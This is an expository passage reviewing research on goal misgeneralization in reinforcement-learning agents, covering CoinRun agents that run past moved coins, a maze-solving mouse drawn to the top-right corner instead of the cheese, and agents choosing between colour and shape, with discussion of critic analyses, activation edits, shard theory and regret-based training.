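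A gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance with that many levels, but it doesn't show that the coin attracted the agent. The baseline program doesn't try to avoid monsters or lava, so it must often die before reaching a coin that a more careful runner would hit by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think this could explain the whole difference.

Scores on unmodified levels are just as easy to misread. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that an agent choosing actions at random scored 3.28 out of 10 on new, easy CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place. That means it reached the coin about a third of the time. A moderate score is therefore poor evidence that an agent is looking for coins.

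A better comparison tests the same agent with the coin visible and with it invisible. The agent can get an invisible coin only by accident, and its skill at avoiding obstacles is the same in both conditions. Shah and colleagues found that their original agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, which suggests it was still slightly drawn to the coin.

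These two findings don't quite agree. The agents differed in network, training method and number of levels, so the coin may have kept a little influence on one agent and almost none on the other. With the weights used earlier to illustrate the prototype account, 1.5 for the wall and 0.5 for the coin, an agent should turn toward a coin when no wall is in view. A coin weight close to zero would fit both studies better.

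The method used to choose an agent's actions can also hide a weak attraction to the coin. The experimenter can either sample actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Keshari's experiment, the same trained CoinRun networks scored 5.72 with sampling and 3.57 when they always took the most probable action. Suppose seeing a coin raises the probability of moving towards it from 10% to 20%. Sampling will sometimes show the effect, but always taking the most probable action won't if another action is still more likely. Keshari's agents trained for only 8 million steps, and the gap between the two methods should shrink as a policy becomes more certain of its actions.

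Armstrong and colleagues describe a case in which the standard agent jumps up and down against the right wall indefinitely, although a coin is visible behind the agent. This is evidence that the coin does not attract the agent, but it is not decisive, because an agent that gave the wall more weight than the coin would also stay at the wall. The network also had no chance to learn what to do about a coin on the left of the screen, since none had appeared there in training.

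### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong and colleagues mainly wanted to fix the failure. They built an agent with a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Concept extrapolation is their term for extending what an agent has learned to new surroundings. The agent first trains on ordinary levels, where it learns which situations bring a reward. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, going mostly right, and saves images from the first 50 time steps without receiving any reward information.

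ACE compares the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the training rewards. One corresponds to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

A "prudent" agent maximizes the average of the two candidates, and it got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Alternatively, a person can look at one high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the correct candidate, which gives the agent a single bit of information. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen candidate, this agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. When it was at the right wall with the coin behind it, it went back.

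ACE shows that the training images contain enough information to construct a coin goal, but not that the standard agent had one. ACE builds its candidates separately and also uses images that the standard agent never trained on.

The prudent agent's designers gave it an additive goal in which reaching the end and getting the coin count equally. It beat the random right-mover by almost ten percentage points, while the standard agent beat the right-mover by less than four. If the standard agent also had an additive goal with similar weights, it would probably have done better. The comparison is rough because the prudent agent had already seen levels with moved coins.

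### What the critic responds to

Behaviour shows only the combined effect of the whole network. Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part that estimates future reward, by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

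This is nearly the four-combination test, because the images include the end and other parts of the level, each with and without a coin. The estimates were high at the end of the level and low elsewhere, whether or not a coin was present, as expected from a rule based on the end of the level. This result is also less vulnerable to the problem of scale than an interaction would be, because if the coin has no effect anywhere, stretching or compressing the scale cannot create one.

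A non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect. In the earlier example of a linear model, the coin contributed 10% of the prediction, and an effect of that size might not show up in 950 varied images. But the result is evidence against a goal in which the coin has close to the same weight as the wall.

The comparison doesn't show which features of the end of the level the critic responds to. It might respond to the wall alone, or to a combination of the wall, the shape of the ground and whatever else usually appears there. A prototype without the coin is therefore still possible, but anyone proposing one would need to explain why it leaves out the one object present at every reward.

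Langosco and colleagues looked for the features that raised the critic's estimate using attribution maps, which show how much the estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws (spinning blades that kill the character) stood out only occasionally. Buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, which made the direction of the effects hard to interpret, so the researchers considered only the size of the effects. They concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

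The maps are weaker evidence than the 950 images. Sensitivity to a small change in a few pixels is different from the effect of removing an object, and a wall covers many more pixels than a coin.

### A network with a coin detector

Hilton and colleagues had already found signs that a CoinRun critic could use the coin. They trained a smaller network on the original game for about 2 billion time steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. They divided its value estimate among the activations of a middle layer and grouped those activations into a few features. One feature responded strongly to coins and usually raised the estimate.

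In one episode, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step. The network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 950 images, where coins had no significant effect, because the two networks were different and the false coin was beside a wall, as real coins always were in training. It's unclear from one incident whether the shape would have had any effect away from a wall.

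Hilton and colleagues also explain why it is hard to tell how much each object contributes. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both are equally accurate in training, and so is giving all 2 points to the wall. They differ only when the coin and wall are apart:

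| How the network divides the 2 points | Coin beside the wall | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Mostly to the coin | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| All to the wall | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three rows are weighted sums, but Langosco and colleagues' critic came closest to the last.

Hilton and colleagues' network also ran past the coins in levels where they had been moved. In an early attempt to find out why, researchers applied the same attribution tools to those levels. Coins generally no longer raised the value estimate. They also no longer had a feature to themselves, but shared several features with buzzsaws or coloured ground. One interpretation is that the network recognized coins only in their usual surroundings. That would fit an account that multiplies matches better than one that adds them, because under multiplication a coin in the wrong place would lose most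 of its effect.

Jacob Hilton gave several reasons for caution about those experiments. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the test used a later version without the squares in the corner of the screen that show the character's speed, so more had changed than the position of the coin. The researchers had also chosen which features to examine using the altered levels, where the coin feature might still have been active but too weak to be selected. Finally, the tools illustrate a feature with the images that activate it most, so a feature can appear to be about coins even when coins contribute little to it.

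Hilton also noted that the coin's attribution could drop for two reasons. The early layers might respond less to a coin in unfamiliar surroundings, or the later layers might give the same response less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture. The difference matters because ignoring the coin shows what the network's goal is only if the network still recognizes the coin.

Hilton and colleagues' method for editing a network could help separate the two. They changed the weights so that later layers no longer received the signal from a chosen feature. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. The unedited network died from buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. They removed the features for buzzsaws and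 left-moving enemies, but not the one for coins. Removing the coin feature and measuring the critic's estimate both at the wall and away from it would come close to the direct test of a weighted sum.

More recent work on CoinRun has not done this. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five kinds of agent using maps of the pixels that influence them, but each agent trained on only 10 levels for 1 million steps. Hilton and colleagues found that even 100 levels were too few to produce features they could interpret. Networks trained on 100 levels completed only 62% and 64% of new levels, compared with 99% for those trained on 100,000. The value estimate of one of the 100-level networks rose smoothly during a level, which suggested that it had memorized how long the level took. An agent that has memorized its levels has little need for a concept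 of the target, so maps of the pixels that influence it are weak evidence of what the agent that ran past the coin had learned.

### The permeable wall

The critic helps train the actor but has no influence on what the agent does during a test, so Langosco and colleagues checked whether the actor's behaviour matched the critic's estimates. They changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. If the actor had been seeking the places with the highest estimates, it should have stopped there or turned back after going through the wall. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

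Langosco and colleagues concluded that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, so the difference must come from how each uses the same visual information.

The actor and critic could diverge because they learn different things. The actor learns from actions that turn out better or worse than the critic predicted. In training, moving right at the end of the level led to the coin, which ended the level. The agent was never at the wall with no coin to collect, so the actor had no chance to learn to stop there. The critic only had to predict that reward was near, and the end of the level was a good sign of that.

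The experiment is strong evidence that the actor's behavior diverged from the critic's value estimates, but weaker evidence that the actor had no target. An agent that aims for the wall might also keep pressing right and pass through a permeable one, because it has always approached from the left and pushing against a solid wall carries no penalty. The wall would then be behind it, in a position the agent had never seen, and it might fail to return because it did not recognize the wall from the other side.

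### A target, a cue or a habit

A goal that gives substantial weight to both the coin and the wall fits the evidence worst. The coin was present at every reward, and agents learned to pursue it when its position varied, so such networks can learn this cue. Yet the coin had no significant effect on Langosco and colleagues' critic, and hiding it made almost no difference to the rewards of Shah and colleagues' agents. Langosco and colleagues did find a small pull toward the coin, which is consistent with a weighted sum dominated by the wall. But such a sum behaves almost exactly like a single-cue rule, so calling it a prototype would add little to the prediction.

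The critic is therefore best described as responding to the end of the level, whether to the wall alone or to several features that occur there. The actor may not represent a destination at all. It could follow a policy of moving right unless something dangerous is in the way. This policy would still have to depend on details of the image, because the agent times its jumps and avoids enemies. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the standard agent stayed on the left rather than go near some monsters. This kind of policy explains why the agent runs past coins, jumps at a solid wall and walks through a permeable one.

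Koch and colleagues suggested that agents learn this policy because it is simple in terms of actions. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post, offers a reason why simplicity might matter. A simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, so more settings of the network produce it, and training is more likely to reach one of them. With three parameters, for instance, a goal that fixes one leaves a plane of possible settings, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line.

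The post applies this argument to two goals, "pick up the coin and go to the end" and "go to the end". The second is bound to be simpler, because it is part of the first. But the intended goal was only to get the coin, and it isn't obvious that recognizing a coin takes more parameters than recognizing the end of a level. The argument works better for "always travel right", a goal the post mentions in a footnote, because it doesn't require the network to recognize a destination.

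A reply to the post suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than their simplicity. That order would also favour the habit of moving right. Even random play reached the coin in about a third of Keshari's levels, and every successful run had to move farther right than left. Reward could therefore encourage moving right from the start, before the network had learned to recognize coins or walls. Once the agent reliably reached the end, it would already be getting the coin, leaving little error from which to learn about the coin itself. This is a conjecture, but one could test it by examining copies of the network saved at different points in training.

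A more direct but imperfect test would use mirror-image levels, with the start on the right and the end wall on the left. An agent with a habit of moving right should stay near the start, while one that seeks the end wall should head left. But an agent that has only ever run right may not know how to cross obstacles in the other direction, so it could fail to reach the wall even if that were its goal. A maze largely avoids this problem, because an agent has to learn to move in every direction to get through it.

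## The maze agent drawn to both cheese and corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on mazes in which a mouse starts at the bottom left and must reach a piece of cheese. The cheese can be anywhere in the original game, but they put it in the top right corner of every training maze. When they later put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the top right corner. Always moving in one direction can't explain this, so the mouse's policy must depend somehow on where the corner is.

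### Spreading the cheese over a larger region

Langosco and colleagues then made the corner a less reliable guide. They trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random in a top-right region, whose size ranged from 1×1 to 16×16 squares across agents. Agents trained on larger regions were better at finding cheese that could be anywhere in the maze. Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, though, location still influenced the agents until the region was quite large.

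Alex Turner reports in *Maze-solving agents* (2023) that the agent trained on a 1×1 region never goes out of its way for cheese, the 2×2 agent rarely does, and agents trained on larger regions do. Training frequencies don't explain this difference, because cheese was at the target in every level for all these agents. If a goal's weights followed those frequencies, cheese would count equally for all of them. The corner does count for less as the region grows, as the frequencies would predict.

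An agent trained with the cheese always in the corner (a 1×1 region) could earn the reward every time by going there. When the cheese could be anywhere in a 5×5 region, an agent that went to the exact corner would usually miss it, and training would keep correcting the agent until it also responded to the sight of the cheese. As in CoinRun, the agent's errors during training seem to have influenced what it learned to pursue more than how often a feature was at the target.

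### Predicting where the mouse goes

The agent trained on the 5×5 region goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to predict which it would do. The agent's network receives the whole maze as input at once and has no memory. The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner start together and split at a fork, where the agent has to choose.

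Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had such a fork and had cheese outside the 5×5 region. They then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese would be right in 71.4% of these mazes. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time in mazes held back for testing. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three was longer. Leaving out one distance at a time gives a rough idea of what each contributes:

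| Distance left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Fork to cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| Fork to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

Leaving out just one of the two distances from the fork makes little difference because they are closely correlated (0.886), so each can largely replace the other.

An earlier online post with the same title, by Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023), included a fourth distance, from the fork to the corner. Contrary to their expectations, the mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was farther from the corner. A reader warned that correlated measurements can give a regression misleading coefficients, even ones with the wrong sign. In a follow-up, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) repeated the regression with many combinations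 of distances and concluded that the effect of the fourth distance was a statistical artefact.

They were confident about two of the other three, the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. They also edited mazes by hand to change the number of steps without changing the straight-line distances, and longer paths reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. They had only weak evidence for the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy.

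The two write-ups differ on one detail. Grietzer and Turner say the coefficient for the distance from cheese to corner changed sign a few times across 200 random combinations of measurements, while Mini and colleagues say it never did. Either way, this distance adds far more accuracy than the other two.

### Cheese in its usual place

In training, the cheese was always in or near the corner. Cheese near the corner is therefore typical for this agent, as a chair is typical furniture, while cheese at the bottom left is atypical, like a telephone considered as furniture. If the agent had stored its goal as a prototype that included both the cheese and its usual location, cheese would attract it more when near the corner, and the regression suggests that it does.

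Two mazes in the post by Turner and colleagues illustrate the effect. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour to pick up the cheese on its way to the top-right corner. In the other, the cheese is farther from the corner, and the mouse doesn't make a two-square detour to get it.

The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner also predicted the mouse's behaviour better than the number of steps between them, with an accuracy of 77.3% compared with 73.2% when each was used alone. An agent that cared only about saving time should respond to the number of steps. A response to straight-line distance is closer to what one would expect if the network were comparing the current image with those it saw in training.

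Other explanations are possible. Cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze, so part of the effect may come from the size of the maze. The regression also predicts whether the mouse reaches the cheese rather than which way it turns at the fork. The agent picks its actions at random from the policy's probabilities, so it has more chances to go wrong on a long path even if it is equally attracted to the cheese. Grietzer and Turner avoided this second problem in their hand-edited mazes by looking directly at the probability of the first step towards the cheese. They report that changing the cheese's distance from the corner by hand also changed how likely the mouse was to go for the cheese, though they describe their experience with these edits as extensive but not rigorous.

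The regression's success also isn't evidence that the network computes a weighted sum, because logistic regression fits a weighted sum whatever process produced the data.

Grietzer and Turner came close to proposing a prototype account. They suspected that the agent's conditions for pursuing cheese generalize from past rewards in a "soft" way, so that the agent is more inclined to pursue cheese the closer it is to the corner, and also the closer it is to the mouse. They describe this inclination as stronger in situations "similar to historical reinforcement events". Their description fits stored examples as well as a stored average, because cheese near the corner resembles both.

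### Channels that track the cheese

A network like this one processes an image in layers, each of which produces a stack of grids called channels. Each value in a grid depends mainly on the corresponding part of the image. Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 values (32,768 values in total). They inspected the channels by eye and found eleven with high values wherever the cheese was.

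To check that these channels carried information about the cheese and not the walls, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the most probable action at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

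Mini and colleagues then set a single value in one of these channels, channel 55, to a high number, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot in the maze. The mouse often went there, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. They then removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to take the direct path to each square. They scored each path by the geometric mean of the probabilities of its steps, so that long and short paths could be compared fairly. On 13×13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

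The gap between these averages grows over a whole path because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3% of the time, compared with about 2.6% at 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also have other ways of detecting cheese.

These edits help answer a question that CoinRun left open, whether a network fails to recognize an object in an unusual place or recognizes it but gives it less weight. Mini and colleagues could insert the same strong cheese signal anywhere in the maze, so the network didn't need to recognize the cheese itself. The mouse was still harder to steer to squares far from its usual route between the bottom left and the top right. When they copied in the channel values from a maze with distant cheese, the mouse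 often ignored that signal and went to the top right. So at least part of the effect of location must arise after the network detects the cheese.

Even without an edit, the mouse was less likely to visit those distant squares. To account for this, Mini and colleagues divided the path probability after an edit by the probability before it. Editing raised the probability at every distance from the usual route, so a signal for cheese has some effect even in atypical places.

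A later project traced the failure to the network's last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose the action. Some channels in this layer corresponded to directions. In mazes like those in training, high total activation in channel 121 meant that the path to the cheese led up, and the mouse went up. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, when the total was high, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, although the cheese usually lay in another direction. Setting this channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with cheese at the bottom right.

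A similar channel corresponded to moving right. In unfamiliar mazes where its total was high, the path to the right led to the cheese in about a third of cases and to the corner in the rest. So by this stage the network uses the same channels to steer towards either destination. A single blended goal could produce this result, but so could two separate goals, since pursuing either one requires moving the same mouse.

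### Shard theory

Turner and colleagues interpret the agent through shard theory, according to which reinforcement learning produces several goals, or "shards". Each shard influences behaviour more strongly in some contexts than in others, depending on the situations in which it earned reward. On this view, the maze agent has a cheese shard, which is more active when the cheese is near the mouse or near the corner, and at least one other shard that draws it to the top right.

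Turner argues that no single goal explains both the 5×5 agent's training and its behavior. Going to the corner wouldn't have earned full reward in training, because the cheese was usually on another square of the region. Going to the cheese would have, but the trained agent doesn't do so consistently. If training selected the goal that earned the most reward, and the network's biases only broke ties, the agent should always pursue the cheese. A commenter replied that hardly anyone holds such a strong view of what training selects.

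Researchers can change the mouse's attraction to the cheese and to the corner separately. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with the cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the mouse moved around the maze made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. The top-right vector is the difference between the activity in a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the activity in the original maze. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, often even in a different maze. Making both changes at once produced both effects.

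We would expect this from separate shards, but also from a weighted sum, since removing one term leaves the others in place. Both accounts also have trouble explaining the results of the opposite edits. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it avoid the corner. The first result might mean the network already detected the cheese as strongly as it could, but Turner had no explanation for the second.

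The evidence that most clearly favours shards over a simple trade-off is also the weakest. If the agent assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounted both for the time needed to reach them, only the number of steps should matter, not the straight-line distance. Turner's team, which recorded predictions before publishing any results (a practice Turner explains in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*), had used shard theory to predict an effect of straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese. The first regression found this effect, but it made no difference to accuracy in the second batch of runs.

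### One blended target or several pulls

A commenter on Turner's post suggested that the agent might be maximizing something like x + y, plus 10 for finding the cheese, where x and y are its coordinates. This is a weighted sum of location and cheese, so it is essentially a prototype account. In a maze whose top right corner is at (24, 24), the corner scores 48. The agent would therefore go to cheese at (20, 20), which scores 50, but would choose the corner over cheese at (15, 15), which scores 40. The formula ignores path length, but it explains why cheese attracts the agent more when it is near the corner.

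A shard account can produce the same choices. Let D be the number of squares, counted across and up, between the cheese and the corner. Suppose the corner has a constant pull of 20, and the cheese has a pull of 30 − D, or 0 if that is negative. The agent then chooses the cheese whenever D is less than 10, as it does under the commenter's formula. If the pulls had these values, no number of choices between cheese and corner could distinguish the two accounts.

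The commenter's formula and the shard account do differ in how much the cheese adds to the square it is on. It adds 10 everywhere under the formula, but under the shard account it adds 26 when it is 4 squares from the corner and only 5 when it is 25 squares away. A researcher could repeat the four-combination test with the usual location in place of the wall, adding cheese at various distances from the corner but always the same number of steps from the mouse, and measuring how much the odds of a step towards it change. Odds suit this test because effects that add in the network's action scores multiply the odds. If the cheese multiplied the odds by the same factor at every distance, that would favour a sum. A change that shrank with distance from the corner would favour shards or the multiplicative exemplar account.

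Existing results only hint at how that test would turn out. One experiment removed the walls inside the maze and put cheese in various places, including the bottom left corner. Cheese changed the mouse's direction when the mouse was nearby but had little effect at a distance. Cheese therefore attracts the mouse somewhat even in the least typical corner, but the experiment didn't measure whether the attraction was weaker there than at the top right. Without cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only when it was near the edges of the empty maze. If a single target had attracted it from everywhere, its direction would have been more consistent.

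A more direct test of whether the agent stores an average would place the cheese in either the top-right or the bottom-right region during training. Its average position would then be halfway up the right side, where there had never been any cheese. In a test maze without cheese, an agent that had stored this average should head there. An agent with two shards, or one that responds according to how closely the maze resembles individual training scenes, should go to one of the two corners.

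A reader proposed this kind of training in the comments on Grietzer and Turner's post and asked where the agent would end up when it missed the cheese. The reader expected it to find the cheese well over 69% of the time. Turner tentatively guessed that, without cheese, the agent would go far to the right and end up either high or low, but he was unsure whether it would have two corner shards or a general tendency to move right. The middle of the right side would be the most surprising outcome under shard theory and would best support the idea that the agent stores an average prototype. But an agent might instead store two prototypes, which would make it hard to distinguish from one with two shards.

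An easier version of the test compares agents trained on regions of different sizes. The centre of a 5×5 region is two squares from the corner in each direction, and the centre of a 15×15 region is seven squares away. In a maze without cheese, an agent that stored the average position should stop farther from the corner if it trained on a larger region, at least in mazes big enough to contain the whole region. Region size should not have this effect on an agent that heads for the corner itself. The 5×5 agent stops short of the corner in some mazes, but this is weak evidence that it stored an average, because it also sometimes goes to places that are neither the cheese nor the corner.

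The debate may also matter less for agents with more varied training. The same reader predicted that the 15×15 agent would get the cheese more than 95% of the time, and Turner agreed that this was close to what Langosco and colleagues had found. "Go to the cheese" describes such an agent's goal well, though Turner found a few mazes in which it passed up the cheese.

### How many unusual levels it takes

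Grietzer and Turner's reader also expected that a slightly different set of training levels would be enough to produce an agent that always pursued the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many levels must separate a proxy from the true goal before ordinary training teaches the true goal. They built three environments:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In distinguishing levels it is elsewhere.
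- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish. In distinguishing levels they are in different places.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns reward by opening chests with keys. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The share of distinguishing levels in training was 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100%. Each agent was then tested on 256 distinguishing levels. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents in the corner and key environments pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough to prevent this. These results are broadly in line with CoinRun, where 2% made a large difference, but the threshold depends on the task.

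As in CoinRun, an agent that stored its goal as an average of training targets would not show these thresholds. In the corner environment, raising the share of distinguishing levels from 1% to 10% would lower the corner's weight only from 0.99 to 0.90. Putting 10% of the cheese in random places would also shift the average position by only about 0.6 of a square in each direction, if the maze is 13 squares across and the displaced cheese is spread evenly. Yet somewhere between 1% and 10%, the agent switches from mostly pursuing the corner to mostly pursuing the cheese.

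Learning from errors can explain such a change. Suppose a linear model learns to predict reward from two cues of equal strength, the cheese and the corner. In most examples both are present and the reward is 1. In a share α of examples only one is present. Half of these have only the cheese and a reward of 1, and the other half have only the corner and a reward of 0. For any α above zero, the error is smallest when the cheese has weight 1 and the corner has weight 0.

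The model takes a long time to reach those weights. Starting from zero, the two weights quickly rise until they add up to about 1, split almost equally. Training then shifts weight from the corner to the cheese at a rate proportional to α. This second stage is about 37 times slower than the first when α is 10%, and about 400 times slower when α is 1%. If training stops too early, the corner therefore keeps substantial weight.

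The linear model predicts that an agent should learn the true goal even if distinguishing levels are rare, as long as it trains for long enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained some agents for substantially longer in the dish environment, but this made them only slightly more robust. Either the agents needed much more training, or the proxy persisted because of something the linear model leaves out. For example, an agent that already gets nearly all the available reward may become more certain of its actions and stop trying alternatives.

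The study mainly aimed to find a better training method, and it proposed minimizing the agent's largest regret across levels. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A program called the adversary looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary can choose levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to pursue the cheese.

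Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in an ideal case. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most ε on any mix of levels, including one containing only distinguishing levels. The proof assumes that the adversary can find or generate such levels and that the reward is correct in them.

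In practice the adversaries were imperfect. One method kept a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also edited those levels to make similar new ones. In the corner environment, every regret-based method taught the agent the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL was robust in all three environments, with any nonzero share of distinguishing levels, when it was given the exact best possible return for each level. When it had to estimate that return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the key environment, where agents rarely got a high return on distinguishing levels by chance.

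These successes are weaker evidence against a stored average than the results of ordinary training. An adversary that keeps replaying levels with displaced cheese changes the targets the agent trains on, so the average of those targets would change too. In ordinary training, the original mix of levels fixes the average, and that average doesn't explain when agents learn to pursue the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mapped where the agents succeeded by testing one agent for each training method and mix of levels in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 positions. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels or better adversaries reached the cheese in more of these positions. A weighted sum can produce this kind of gradual improvement. In the commenter's formula, raising the bonus for cheese from 10 to 20 doubles the maximum distance from the corner at which the agent still chooses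 the cheese. The agent's goal could therefore still be a weighted sum of cheese and location, with the weight on cheese depending on how much training had corrected the agent for going to an empty corner.

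## The agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line

The maze agent had to choose between an object, the cheese, and a location, the corner. Langosco and colleagues also tested a choice between two visual features. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that lay in a different place in each maze, so location was no help. For the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem, which had the target's colour, and a red diagonal line, which had its shape, both placed at random. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs.

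Every target in training was both yellow and a line, so the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer a yellow gem or a red line. Choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this preference by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Their results suggest that "yellow" was never one of the agents' features. This challenges the obvious conclusion on the prototype account, that the agent's stored target gives more weight to colour than to shape.

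### Objects the agent could not see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first reran the original experiment and found a flaw in its images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares across, each square is then two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The two yellows also differed slightly in shade, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

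In many mazes, then, the agent had no real choice. If the two objects disappear independently, both are visible in about 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent that cared equally about colour and shape, and went to whatever it could see, would take the gem about 65% of the time. Invisible lines could account for much of the 89%, but probably not all of it. The scoring may also have favoured the gem. Langosco and colleagues excluded mazes in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, but they don't mention excluding mazes in which the gem blocked the way to the line.

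Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may also have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, for mazes where it couldn't see the line. Some of their own agents reached invisible objects in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so these agents must have had some way of searching.

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek used 5-by-5 mazes with no dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours and ended the run when the agent reached either one. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained on yellow lines again preferred the yellow gem to the red line, reaching it first 81% of the time.

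That is about as strong as a preference can look in this maze. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated 80% as a full preference. An agent that could not detect the red line would be expected to get the same score, so the score alone doesn't show whether the agent detected the line but preferred the gem, or didn't detect the line at all.

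### One hundred agents with the same training

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds, changing only the random seed. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and faced the same 1,000 new mazes in each test. The researchers recorded which object each agent reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps, so a much higher number indicated that the agent had lost its capabilities, not just changed its goal.

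Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line. When it was blue, they all preferred the gem, and some became less capable. The online version of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* highlights two fully capable agents, named by their seeds. Agent-3016 prefers the green line, and Agent-3472 prefers the yellow gem.

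A simple preference for yellow over shape can't explain these results. The gem and the line's shape were the same in all three tests. If the agents had valued yellow more than the line's shape, changing the line from red to green should have made no difference.

### Yellow as red plus green

A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. Pure yellow is full red, full green and no blue. People see it as a colour in its own right, but the network receives no separate signal for yellow, only a red signal and a green one in the same place. On a black background, the objects share these features with the yellow line:

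| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Line shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the target) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow gem | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red line | Yes | No | Yes |
| Green line | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blue line | No | No | Yes |

The yellow gem and the red line both contain red, so the choice between them depends on how the agent weighs green against shape. With a green line, the choice is between red and shape, and with a blue line, it is between red and green together and shape. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce the usual choices. With weights of 1 for red, 3 for green and 2 for shape, the gem scores 4, the red line 3, the green line 5 and the blue line 2, so the agent would take the gem over a red or blue line but not over a green one. If red also had a weight of 3, the agent would take the gem every time, as some agents did.

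I chose those weights to fit, of course, so they show only that a sum is possible.

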